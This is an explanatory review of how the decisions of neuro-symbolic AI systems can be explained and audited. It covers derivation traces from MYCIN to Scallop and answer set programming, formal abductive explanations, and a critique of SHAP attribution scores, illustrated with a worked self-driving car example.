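# Explaining and Auditing the Decisions of Neuro-Symbolic AI Systems

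## Hybrid systems and the questions asked of their decisions

A neuro-symbolic system is an AI system that uses both learned neural components and explicit symbolic reasoning to reach a decision. The neural component is typically an image classifier or a language model. It learns from examples and can handle raw, noisy input such as camera frames or free text. The symbolic component, which may be a logic program, a planner or a constraint solver, derives conclusions from explicit rules that people can read. Symbols connect the two. A symbol, also called a "concept", is a named variable, such as "pedestrian", whose value the neural component supplies and the symbolic component uses.

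Engineers combine symbolic reasoning with neural networks because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Symbolic reasoning is sound, but it breaks down when information is incomplete and can require too much computation in complex environments (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*). Neural networks learn well from data but often provide no explicit reasoning. Combining them makes decisions difficult to audit, because part of a decision comes from readable rules and part from learned weights.

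### A running example

In an invented example, a car's network processes a camera frame and outputs scores of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light". A rule requires the car to stop if either is present. A constraint, meaning a formally stated condition that an output, action or plan must satisfy, forbids driving on while a pedestrian is ahead. The car stops. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini, 2023) uses a similar example, in which a vehicle chooses between stopping and going based on red lights, green lights and pedestrians.

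In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) propose a general definition that fits many systems of this kind. Under this definition, a system's output is the sum of the network's degrees of belief in every combination of symbol values that satisfies the logical formula. If the car's two scores, 0.9 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for a red light, are independent probabilities, "pedestrian and red light" has probability 0.18, "pedestrian only" 0.72, "red light only" 0.02 and "neither" 0.08. The rule calls for a stop in every case except "neither", so the probability of stopping is 0.92. A shorter calculation, 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) × 0.2, gives the same figure.

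Other logics would give different numbers. One form of fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, computes "either" as the sum of the two scores, capped at 1, and would return 1 here. Some systems pick the most probable combination of symbols before they apply any rule. They would count "pedestrian" as true and "red light" as false, so the car would stop because of "pedestrian" alone. An auditor who finds a number in the car's log therefore needs to know which logic produced it.

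### Four ways to join the components

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems into six types, ordered by how closely the neural and symbolic parts are integrated. Several rival schemes have appeared since, and Scaraggi and colleagues find that none is universally accepted. For an audit, the most useful question about an architecture is where the rules are when the system makes a decision, and the answer differs across four arrangements.

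In the car's system, perception feeds a reasoner. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts a concept extractor and an inference layer. The extractor turns the image into scores for the symbols, and the inference layer works out which action fits those scores and the rules. Developers usually train the whole system on correct actions only, because labelling every pedestrian and every red light is expensive.

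NeurASP, a Sudoku system, illustrates this division of labour: a neural network reads digits from images and a logic solver fills in the grid. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that after 25 training examples, NeurASP satisfied every Sudoku constraint, taking the digits as the network had read them. SATNet, which learns the rules from data, fell from 98.3% accuracy to 3.2% when puzzles had 17–34 given digits instead of the 31–42 it had trained on. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since NeurASP's network only had to read digits while SATNet had to learn Sudoku, but that difference is largely the paper's point. When a solver applies the rules, errors arise in perception rather than reasoning, and an engineer can look for a misread digit as a distinct fault.

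In a second arrangement, a language model calls a solver or planner. The model translates a request from ordinary language into a formal problem, a step called formalization, and the solver does the inference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two well-known designs. In Logic-LM, the model uses the solver's error messages to correct its translation. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and external verifiers critique them, in a loop. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) applies the approach to zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines facts such as who lives in which house. Errors in the translation can make the solver's conclusions wrong, and Kong and colleagues add that tool use restores correctness only if the system treats the tool's answer as the source of truth.

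A checker can also filter a learned policy, meaning a trained function that goes straight from a situation to an action. If the car had such a policy and it proposed driving on, the checker would compare the proposal with "pedestrian", find a conflict with the constraint, and substitute a stop. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sharply between encouraging compliance, as rewards and penalties in training do, and enforcing it with an explicit layer of this kind, such as a shield. Even an enforced guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

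Finally, developers can use the rules only as a training penalty. The standard example is semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the constraint. Suppose the car's network also learned to output the action, and assigned independent probabilities of 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.3 to "drive on". The forbidden combination has probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the permitted combinations together have 0.73, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring this loss towards zero.

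After training, the deployed network no longer uses the rule. It computes its most probable output from the image alone, and Marconato and colleagues note that developers can even delete the compiled rules to save memory. When the car trained with the penalty stops, its log can therefore contain an image, a set of weights and a score for "stop", but no step at which a rule was applied to a symbol, because no such step took place. An auditor can still test the output against the constraint afterwards, which would establish whether the car complied on this occasion but not why. The penalty also does not guarantee future compliance, since a network that reached zero loss in training may still break the rule on new images.

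*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic loss with a semantic probabilistic layer, which stays on top of the network during use and keeps the rules in place. With the same numbers, such a layer would reduce the probability of the forbidden combination, "pedestrian" and "drive on", from 0.27 to zero, so the system could never output it. It would then divide the remaining probabilities by 0.73, and the probability of driving on would fall from 0.30 to about 0.04.

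In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) compared building probabilistic logic into a system's architecture with adding the same logic to the training loss as a penalty. They used a common test task, adding two numbers whose digits appear as images of handwriting. With one-digit numbers, the system with built-in logic reached 97.90% accuracy and the penalized network reached 97.26%. With four-digit numbers, the figures were 91.76% and 0.04%. The penalized network had to learn addition itself, while the other system only had to read digits. Derkinderen and colleagues did not tune the weight of the penalty and do not offer the experiments as definitive, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks. On a more compact version of the four-digit task, the system with built-in logic took 5.40 milliseconds per batch, against 0.36 for a plain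 network. A penalized network runs as fast as a plain one, which is a good reason to choose a penalty, at least where nobody expects to audit individual decisions.

### Three audit questions

In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) discuss pharmaceutical quality management, where a language model might classify the severity of a contaminated delivery inside a formally modelled workflow. They write that an auditor needs to know why the system took a given action at that point, what evidence it considered, and whether the formal constraints held. They conclude that no single explainability technique answers all three questions.

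In the car, the answer to each question comes from a different component. The reasoner's recorded steps, called the derivation, show why the car stopped. "Pedestrian" was true, and the rule requires a stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present. The derivation contains nothing about the evidence in the image, because the reasoner received only the number 0.9. Finding out what led to that number, whether a person at the kerb or a life-size advertisement, requires examining the network. The checker records whether the constraint held, and here it compared "stop" with "pedestrian" and found no violation.

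Now suppose that a person is standing in the road, but the network outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian" and the car drives on. The derivation is valid and the checker logs a pass. Both symbolic answers are correct given the symbols, but the symbols don't match what is in the road.

The location of the answers shifts with the architecture:

| Arrangement | Why this action? | What evidence? | Did the constraints hold? |
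|---|---|---|---|
| Perception feeding a reasoner | The reasoner's derivation | Inside the network, apart from the scores it reports | The reasoner, for constraints that it includes |
| Language model calling a solver | The solver's derivation, starting from the model's translation | Inside the language model | The solver, for the problem as translated |
| Checker filtering a policy | The checker's rule if it blocked an action; otherwise inside the policy | Inside the policy and the perception network | The checker's log |
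| Rules as a training penalty | Inside the network | Inside the network | No record unless someone runs a separate check |

Good average performance cannot replace the information in the last column. Kong and colleagues point out that accuracy describes a whole distribution of cases, whereas an auditor asks about one output. An auditor who knows only that a system is right 99.9% of the time cannot tell whether today's decision was one of the exceptions.

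### Faithful, post-hoc and by-design explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, while a merely plausible explanation fits the decision but may be false. If a self-driving car stops because of a shadow and a language model attached to it writes "I saw a pedestrian", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

The terms "post-hoc" and "by-design" describe where an explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the decision and reconstructs how the system might have reached it. A by-design explanation records the steps the system took to decide. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that researchers blur the two, although rules that constrain an output are quite different from a rationale that someone reconstructs later.

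Whether an explanation is by-design or post-hoc does not determine whether it is faithful. Rombach and colleagues come close to equating by-design with faithful and post-hoc with unfaithful when they call a symbolic process trace "faithful by construction" and a language model's rationale a reconstruction that may not match its internal computation. They are right about the symbolic steps themselves. Marra and colleagues call a whole system interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is of limited complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A network can fail the second condition through a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that still yields correct decisions in training. Even when both conditions hold, the trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation and does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. A post-hoc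 explanation may be accurate, but it needs testing.

Attribution methods, a common post-hoc technique for the neural part, score how much each input feature contributed to an output. SHAP, one of the best known, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds features to a baseline in every possible order, records how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes. For example, the car's stopping score is 0.92, and the baseline has both symbols at zero. "Pedestrian" raises the score by 0.9 if it is added first and by 0.72 if it is added after "red light", which averages to 0.81. "Red light" gets 0.11, and the two add up to 0.92. With thousands of pixels instead of two symbols, there are far too many orders to try, so software estimates the averages.

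Such scores bear on the question about evidence, but they don't show that the rule was an "or", or whether any constraint held. Some hybrid systems use them to produce more readable explanations. In *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), a language model combines SHAP scores with clinical notes to explain predictions of death from acute heart failure. The resulting prose did much better than SHAP-based explanations on metrics described as human-aligned. This is evidence about how the explanations read, not about whether they describe the prediction more accurately.

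### How much research addresses explanation

Explainability is one of the main reasons people give for building neuro-symbolic systems, yet most of the research has addressed other topics. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed 167 papers from 2020 to 2024, dropped nine, and found that 44 of the remaining 158 (28%) addressed explainability, compared with 63% for learning and inference. The 28% is a rough figure because the category also includes trustworthiness and, for most topics, the reviewers included only papers with public code.

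A broader review by Stan, in *Symbols and Neurons*, covers 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning from January 2017 to June 2025. Hybrid systems account for about 45% of them. Stan found few studies with human subjects and inconsistent evaluation methods, which suggests that the field now lacks tests more than it lacks proposals.

### Five views of an adequate explanation

Researchers who agree that these decisions need explaining still differ on what an adequate answer would be. Five views organize much of the work:

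- The symbolic derivation is the explanation. The steps from "pedestrian" to "stop" are what the auditor should get.
- An explanation must guarantee the decision. It should identify a minimal set of input values that would make the car stop whatever the other inputs were.
- An explanation must answer a person's question about the plan, often of the form "why this and not that?" A passenger may want to know why the car stopped when it could have changed lanes.
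- Decisions should be checked against rules first. Blocking a dangerous action matters more than accounting for it later.
- An audit needs a layered record, which keeps the derivation, the neural evidence and the constraint checks together and marks how far each can be trusted.

The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should document a computation, prove something about it, or satisfy the person asking, and whether any of these should take priority over prevention. It is also about how much of the system an explanation has to cover, since a derivation begins only after the network has supplied its symbols. Some of the dispute is factual. The case for relying on derivations is much stronger if learned symbols mean what their names suggest and if formal problems match the requests they are meant to represent. The value of a language model's stated evidence depends on whether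 the model used it, and an explanation's value to an auditor depends on whether it helps people tell good decisions from bad ones.

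## The view that the symbolic derivation is the explanation

People who call neuro-symbolic systems interpretable by design usually have the derivation in mind. The car in the running example stopped because "pedestrian" was true and a rule requires a stop for pedestrians. Those steps produced the decision, so an auditor who reads them is reading the computation itself rather than a reconstruction of it. Marra and colleagues compare the symbols to the middle layer of a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts people have names for and then decides from those concepts alone. The image can affect the decision only through the symbols. A person can therefore trace which symbols led to a prediction and how, correct a symbol that is wrong, and use the correction to fine-tune the network.

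Marra and colleagues' conditions, bounded complexity and shared meanings, still apply. Baaj and Marquis (2025) take a similar view in *Π-NeSy*, where they justify an image's classification by listing the intermediate concepts that a network recognized in it. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a review of papers from 2021 and 2022, Michel-Delétie and Sarker observe that symbols suit explanation because people already explain decisions with rules and decision trees. They also warn that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems, so much of the support for this view comes from argument and worked examples.

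### Rule traces in MYCIN

The view goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which had no neural component. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, worked backwards to the rules that could achieve it, and asked the doctor for the facts needed to apply those rules.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program built a "history tree" in which each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. In one sample session, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program goes one step up the tree and prints the rule it is trying to apply,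 under which, given three laboratory findings, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY goes up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW goes down the tree. For one of the three findings, it produces the rule that established it. For another, the result of a gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could also explain why it had not made a particular decision, by finding the rules that would have led to that decision and reporting what had blocked them.

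William Clancey tried to use these traces to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that they explained much less than he had expected. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 8. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the trace prints only the rule. A student who knows only the rule cannot work out whether to break it when no other drug would save the child. Wallis and Shortliffe found the same gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics without stating that they reinforce each other.

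The traces also left out strategy. MYCIN considered whether an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the infection was bacterial, because the person who wrote the rule had put its clauses in that order. That person had a reason for the order but never recorded it. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, and that order had no medical rationale. The numbers were also hard to interpret. Clancey found that the certainty factors in causal rules mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgment of how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

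The traces were still faithful records of what MYCIN did. Clancey's complaint was that they gave no grounds for doing it. Such a trace is enough for an auditor checking whether a system followed its policy. An auditor who doubts the policy also needs the reasons behind the rules, which somebody has to write down separately. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described such reasons as post-hoc design rationales. In his view, they help people see why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove it correct.

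### Neural predicates in DeepProbLog

A doctor supplied MYCIN's basic facts, but in a neuro-symbolic system many of them come from a neural network as probabilities, and the derivation has to carry those probabilities through to the conclusion. ProbLog, a logic programming language, lets programmers attach a fixed probability to a fact. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) added the neural predicate, a type of fact whose probability is the output of a neural network, and left the rest of the language unchanged. For the car, a network's score of 0.9 would become the probability of the fact "pedestrian".

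The longer version of that work, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), illustrates the method with the question of whether two images of handwritten digits add up to 1. The system first works backwards from the question and keeps only the rules and facts that could help prove that the sum is 1. Digits above 1 drop out, since they cannot be part of a sum of 1. In the example, the network then gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second 0.2 and 0.6. The system turns the remaining rules into a logical formula, compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and evaluates the circuit.

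There are two proofs that the sum is 1. Reading the images as 0 and 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and reading them as 1 and 0 has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a total of 0.50. An auditor can see that nearly all of this probability comes from the first reading.

Training uses the same circuit to calculate how much the probability of the answer would change with each of the network's outputs, and adjusts the network accordingly. These rates of change are also useful in an audit. When the car's scores are 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light", the decision is far more sensitive to an error in the pedestrian score. A small rise in that score increases the probability of stopping by 0.8 times the rise, compared with only 0.1 times for the red-light score.

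### Overlapping proofs and provenance in Scallop

In the digit example the system can add the two proofs together because they exclude each other: an image cannot be both a 0 and a 1. The car's proofs are different. Its rules, with ":-" read as "if", are:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

One proof of "stop" has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.2. Their sum is 1.1, which cannot be a probability. The sum double-counts the case in which a pedestrian and a red light are both present. If the symbols are independent, that case has a probability of 0.18, and subtracting it gives the earlier figure, 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92.

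The independence assumption is questionable here, since pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light. Without it, the two scores imply only that the probability of stopping lies between 0.9 and 1. Marra and colleagues point out that neuro-symbolic systems do not have to treat symbols as independent. A DeepProbLog program, for instance, can give two symbols a common cause. An auditor who relies on the figure of 0.92 should still check whether the programmers modeled any dependence between the symbols.

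Scallop, another neuro-symbolic language, lets the programmer choose how to combine proofs. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, base it on provenance, a record of where each conclusion came from. Every input fact carries a tag. When a rule needs several facts together, Scallop combines their tags with an "and" operation, and when several rules lead to the same conclusion, it merges the tags with an "or" operation. The two operations form a semiring, which means that they obey rules like those of multiplication and addition but do not require subtraction. By the end, each conclusion has a tag built from the facts that support it. How much of its history the tag preserves depends on the semiring:

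| Type of tag | How "or" works | Result for "stop" | What the tag records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, max-min | Take the larger | 0.90 | A score only |
| Number, add-multiply | Add, then cap at 1 | 1.00 | A score only |
| Best proof only | Keep the most probable proof | 0.90 | "Pedestrian" |
| Two best proofs | Keep both, correct for overlap | 0.92 | "Pedestrian"; "red light" |

The last two rows show top-k proofs, a method that keeps the k most probable proofs at each step and computes the probability of the conclusion from them at the end. With k = 1, the computed probability for the car is off by only 0.02, but the method discards the proof that uses the red light. If the pedestrian later turns out to have been a poster, an auditor reading the tag would not learn that the car had a second possible reason to stop. The discarded proof also contributes nothing to training on that example.

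The numerical error can be much larger when a conclusion rests on several proofs of moderate probability. Suppose any of three independent hazards calls for a stop, each has a probability of 0.3, and the car stops when the probability of at least one hazard exceeds 0.5. That probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so the car should stop. A system that keeps only the best proof computes 0.3, and the car drives on. When the conclusion is negated, dropping proofs makes its probability too high instead of too low. In the original example, the probability that there is no reason to stop is 0.08, but a system that kept only the pedestrian proof would put it at 0.10. A rule that permits driving when there is no reason to stop would look slightly safer than it is.

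Programmers accept these losses because exact calculation can take a very large amount of computation. There is no known efficient general method for weighted model counting, which computes the probability of a formula from all its overlapping proofs. Li and colleagues found that k = 3 is usually a good compromise between speed and learning performance. Marra and colleagues describe some newer methods that avoid listing every proof and return certified lower and upper bounds on the probability. An auditor can use these bounds to see how far off the probability could be, but not which proofs are missing. The condition of bounded complexity therefore matters even before anyone reads a derivation, because a system with too many proofs may never compute them all.

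A system can keep explicit proofs without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues tested Scallop on a maze game in which a player has to reach a goal without meeting an enemy. A neural network identified what was in each cell of the image, and the program used logical rules to search for a safe path. The system succeeded in 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while a purely neural system reached 84.9% after 50,000. The Scallop program included the rules of the game, which the neural system had to learn, so the result applies mainly to tasks whose rules people already know.

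### Justification trees in answer set programming

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming that engineers use for tasks such as planning, configuration and diagnosis. The programmer describes a problem with rules and constraints, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that satisfy the rules and that the rules can support. A program may have one answer set, several or none. The solver returns the facts without the steps that lead to them, so explaining an answer set requires another tool.

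*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents one such tool, xclingo. The programmer attaches short texts to rules as comments. The tool then rewrites the program so that the solver also records which rules fired, meaning their conditions held. xclingo uses these records to build a tree with the conclusion at the top and the facts that led to it underneath. It leaves out any step without a text, so the programmer decides how much detail people see.

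Cabalar and colleagues demonstrate xclingo on an electrical circuit. Closing a switch should activate a relay, which closes a second switch and lights a bulb, but the bulb stays dark. The solver finds three answer sets: a power surge damaged the relay, something broke the bulb, or both happened. For the answer set in which both happened, xclingo prints two trees for the fact that the light is off. In one, the light is off because the bulb is damaged, and the bulb is damaged because something broke it. In the other, the light is off because the second switch was open at the start. In the car example, when both symbols are true, xclingo would likewise print one tree for the pedestrian and one for the red light.

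*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) provides the formal basis for a later version of xclingo. It defines an explanation as a graph that links each fact to the facts from which a rule derived it. The graph cannot contain cycles, so two facts cannot support only each other. The paper also proves that the tool's method generates exactly the explanations that fit this definition.

The claim that the derivation is the computation needs qualification here. In *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of these tools, Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) note that most are post-hoc, meaning they reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished. The solver may have reached its answer through guesses and dead ends that do not appear in the tree. MYCIN's history tree and Scallop's tags come from the run itself, whereas xclingo's tree is a valid derivation from the rules, not a log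 of the search. Such a derivation can confirm that the rules support a conclusion, but it does not explain why the solver returned one answer set when the rules allowed others.

Absent facts are harder to explain than present ones. A tool can explain why a fact is true by finding one rule whose conditions held, but to explain why a fact is missing, it has to show that every rule that could have produced the fact failed, and some of those failures may depend on other missing facts. Cabalar and colleagues give the example of a light that is off at the first time step and still off at the twentieth. A full explanation would list every combination of actions that could have switched it on in between but did not happen. For this reason, xclingo leaves conditions of the form "not p" out of its trees.

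That choice keeps the trees readable, but it removes information an accident investigator would want. After a collision, the investigator is likely to ask why the car did not stop. With two rules the answer is short (neither "pedestrian" nor "red light" was true), but with hundreds of rules it may be long. Other tools try to answer such questions. Eiter and colleagues compare ten methods that explain individual facts, and eight of them cover absent facts as well as present ones.

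Even those tools sometimes reach a point where the rules provide no further reason. Eiter and colleagues use a program about an old donkey. One rule has the manager sell the donkey if it is not a musician, and another makes it a musician if the manager has not sold it. Either outcome is consistent with the rules. A system called s(CASP), which works backwards from a question much as MYCIN did, explains the sale by the lack of evidence that the donkey is a musician, then explains that lack of evidence by assuming that the donkey is sold. In such cases, the tool xASP2, described by Alviano (2023) in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, marks some absent facts as assumptions and keeps their number as small as it can, so an auditor can at least see where the derivation depends on a choice.

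Long derivations are a separate problem. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested shortened derivations on people.

### Correcting a symbol and rerunning

A derivation is more useful if people can change it. Suppose again that a person is standing in the road, the light is green, and the network outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light". The probability of stopping is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the car stops only above 0.5, it drives on. An investigator who has the camera frame can replace each score with the true value and run the rules again. Setting "red light" to 0 lowers the result to 0.1, and the car still drives on. Setting "pedestrian" to 1 raises it to 1, and the car stops. The failure came from the network's low score for "pedestrian", and the rules were sound for this case.

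The test can also show that the rules are at fault. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the system may correctly detect neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and the car drives on. No correction to the existing symbols will help, because the system has no symbol for an obstacle and no rule about one.

Changing one symbol at a time can miss a fault. If a car on an empty road with a green light has false scores of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.8 for "red light", the probability for stopping is 0.98 and the car stops. Correcting only the pedestrian score leaves that probability at 0.8, and correcting only the red-light score leaves it at 0.9, so neither error seems to matter on its own. The car drives on only when the investigator corrects both. With a derivation that includes both proofs, the investigator could have seen that the two scores needed testing together, which is another reason to be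 wary of keeping only the best proof. With many symbols there may be too many combinations to try. Abductive explanations identify the sets of inputs that settle a decision.

Intervention of this kind works only if the decision depends on the symbols. Derkinderen and colleagues distinguish systems that use rules as definitions from systems that use them as constraints in training. Their example is an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. When the rule is a definition, the system computes "alarm" from the other two symbols, so a correction to "burglary" carries through to the result. When the rule is only a training penalty, a network predicts "alarm" separately, and changing "burglary" afterwards has no effect on it. An auditor can therefore test a vendor's claim that a system reasons with its symbols by editing a symbol that should matter and checking whether the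 decision changes.

Someone must also know the symbol's true value, so for a past decision the system must have stored the original input. Marra and colleagues add that people must understand the concepts and be able to act on them. "Pedestrian" meets this requirement, but a symbol for some statistical feature of the image would be much harder to correct by hand.

### Where the derivation stops

The main objection to this view is that the derivation does not explain where its input symbols came from. When MYCIN's trace reached the gram stain, it ended with "You said so", and anyone who doubted the result could ask the doctor. The car's trace ends with a score of 0.9 from a network. In many systems, errors are most likely in the network, because the rules are few and people wrote them deliberately, while the network had to learn its categories from examples, such as what a pedestrian looks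 like.

Marra and colleagues accept this limit and reply that researchers can study the neural part separately, for instance by identifying the circuits inside the network that perform a computation or by training replacement models. Separating the parts narrows the remaining question from "Why did the car stop?" to "Why did the network output 0.9 for 'pedestrian'?", and testers can measure how often the network is right about pedestrians without involving the rules.

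The reply offers a convincing way to organize an investigation, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the derivation is the explanation, because it leaves the question about evidence to other methods, whose results may be less certain than a chain of rules. It also depends on "pedestrian" meaning the same thing in the network as in the rules, which training does not guarantee. DeepProbLog's digit reader, for example, learns only from sums, without labels for the digits in individual images. A network trained this way can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which case every step of the derivation may be valid while the names in it mislead the reader.

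## The view that an explanation must guarantee the decision

Researchers in formal explainability want explanations that cover the network as well as the rules and come with a proof. They define an explanation as a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, however the other inputs change. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and their colleagues have developed this approach since about 2019. They argue that attribution methods such as SHAP offer no comparable guarantee and can direct an auditor to the wrong input.

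### Abductive explanations

The definition needs some notation. Let v be the input that the system received, F the set of all possible inputs, κ the function that the system computes, and c its decision on v. A set X of input positions is sufficient for the decision if:

```
for every x in F:   [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ]  →  κ(x) = c
```

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if anyone removes an input from it.

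Suppose each of the car's two symbols is either true or false. If "pedestrian" is true and "red light" is false, the only abductive explanation for stopping is "pedestrian", because the car would stop whatever the light showed. If both are false, the explanation for driving on must include both, since a change in either would stop the car. If both are true, each symbol is sufficient alone, so stopping has two abductive explanations.

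A single decision often has several explanations. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree with four inputs in which either the first and fourth inputs or the third and fourth are enough to guarantee the same outcome. An auditor given only the first pair could wrongly conclude that the third input was irrelevant to the decision.

Formal explainability also includes contrastive explanations. Each is a minimal set of inputs that could alter the decision if their values were free to change. In the same tree, these sets are the fourth input alone, and the first and third together. Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive one, and programs use this to compute one kind from the other. In the case of the car that stopped on an empty road because of two false symbols, correcting one symbol at a time did not reveal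 the fault because the only contrastive set contains both.

For images, a guarantee over every possible input is a severe demand. A weaker version considers only inputs within a distance ε of the original:

```
for every x in F:   [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ]  →  κ(x) = c
```

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the distance is the largest change in any pixel, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel outside X to change by up to 0.1. Setting ε to 1 restores the full guarantee. If ε is too small for any allowed change to alter the network's label for an image, the empty set satisfies the weaker definition. The auditor then knows that the label is stable against small changes, but not which part of the image mattered.

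### Removing inputs one at a time

To find an abductive explanation, a program gives a solver a description of the model, the input values, and the claim that the decision was something other than c. These contradict one another because the model outputs c on that input. The description and the claim are "hard" constraints, which must stay, and the input values are "soft" constraints, which the program may drop. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, but no longer does so if any member is removed. The input values in such a subset form an abductive explanation.

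The simplest way to find one is to go through the input values once, dropping each in turn. If the contradiction remains without a value, the program leaves that value out for good. Otherwise, it puts the value back.

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the first is greater. It reads 000 and 101 and answers no. If the first number's digits are a, b, c and the second's are x, y, z, the hard constraint is the opposite of the system's answer, 4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z. The soft constraints are the six digits as the network read them.

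Suppose the program tests the four trailing digits first. With b and c free, the first number is at most 3, and with y and z free, the second is at least 4. The first number still cannot be greater, so the program drops all four digits. It has to keep both leading digits. If a were also free, the first number could be 7 and the second 4, and if x were free instead, they could be 3 and 0. The explanation is that the first number starts with 0 and the second starts with 1.

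Checking the digits in a different order gives a different explanation. Working from right to left, the program drops the second number, because no second number can be less than 000, and keeps the three digits of the first. Working from left to right, it keeps b = 0, x = 1 and z = 1, which limit the first number to at most 5 and the second to at least 5. All three explanations are minimal, but the pair of leading digits is the smallest. Paul and colleagues therefore use a solver that searches for a smallest subset.

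The rule computed both numbers from all six digits, so a derivation would list all six, while the abductive explanation lists only two. An auditor reconstructing the computation needs the derivation. The abductive explanation is more useful to an auditor who doubts some of the readings, because it proves that errors in the other four digits could not have changed the answer.

### The case against attribution scores

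The formal critique of SHAP applies to the scores themselves, even when they are computed exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates it with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1; otherwise it is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second input. So when both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output.

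SHAP's baseline here is the model's average output over the four combinations, which is 0.75. The average rises to 1 if only the first input is known and to 1.25 if only the second is. With both known, the output is 1. The first input therefore adds 0.25 when it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 when it is revealed second, so its average contribution, which is its SHAP score, is 0. The second input adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and nothing when it is revealed second, so its score is 0.25. SHAP thus gives all the credit to the second input, even though the first settled the outcome and the second made no difference.

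The published version of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example in a more familiar setting. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, and the model predicts one for every honors student. Honors status alone therefore determines the prediction for an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences, yet Létoffé and colleagues report SHAP scores of 0 for honors status, 0.08 for the household and −0.5 for the field of study.

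*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false inputs. It calls an input irrelevant if no abductive explanation of the decision includes that input. In 99.67% of the functions, some irrelevant input had a non-zero score for at least one decision. In 61.72%, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant input ranked first.

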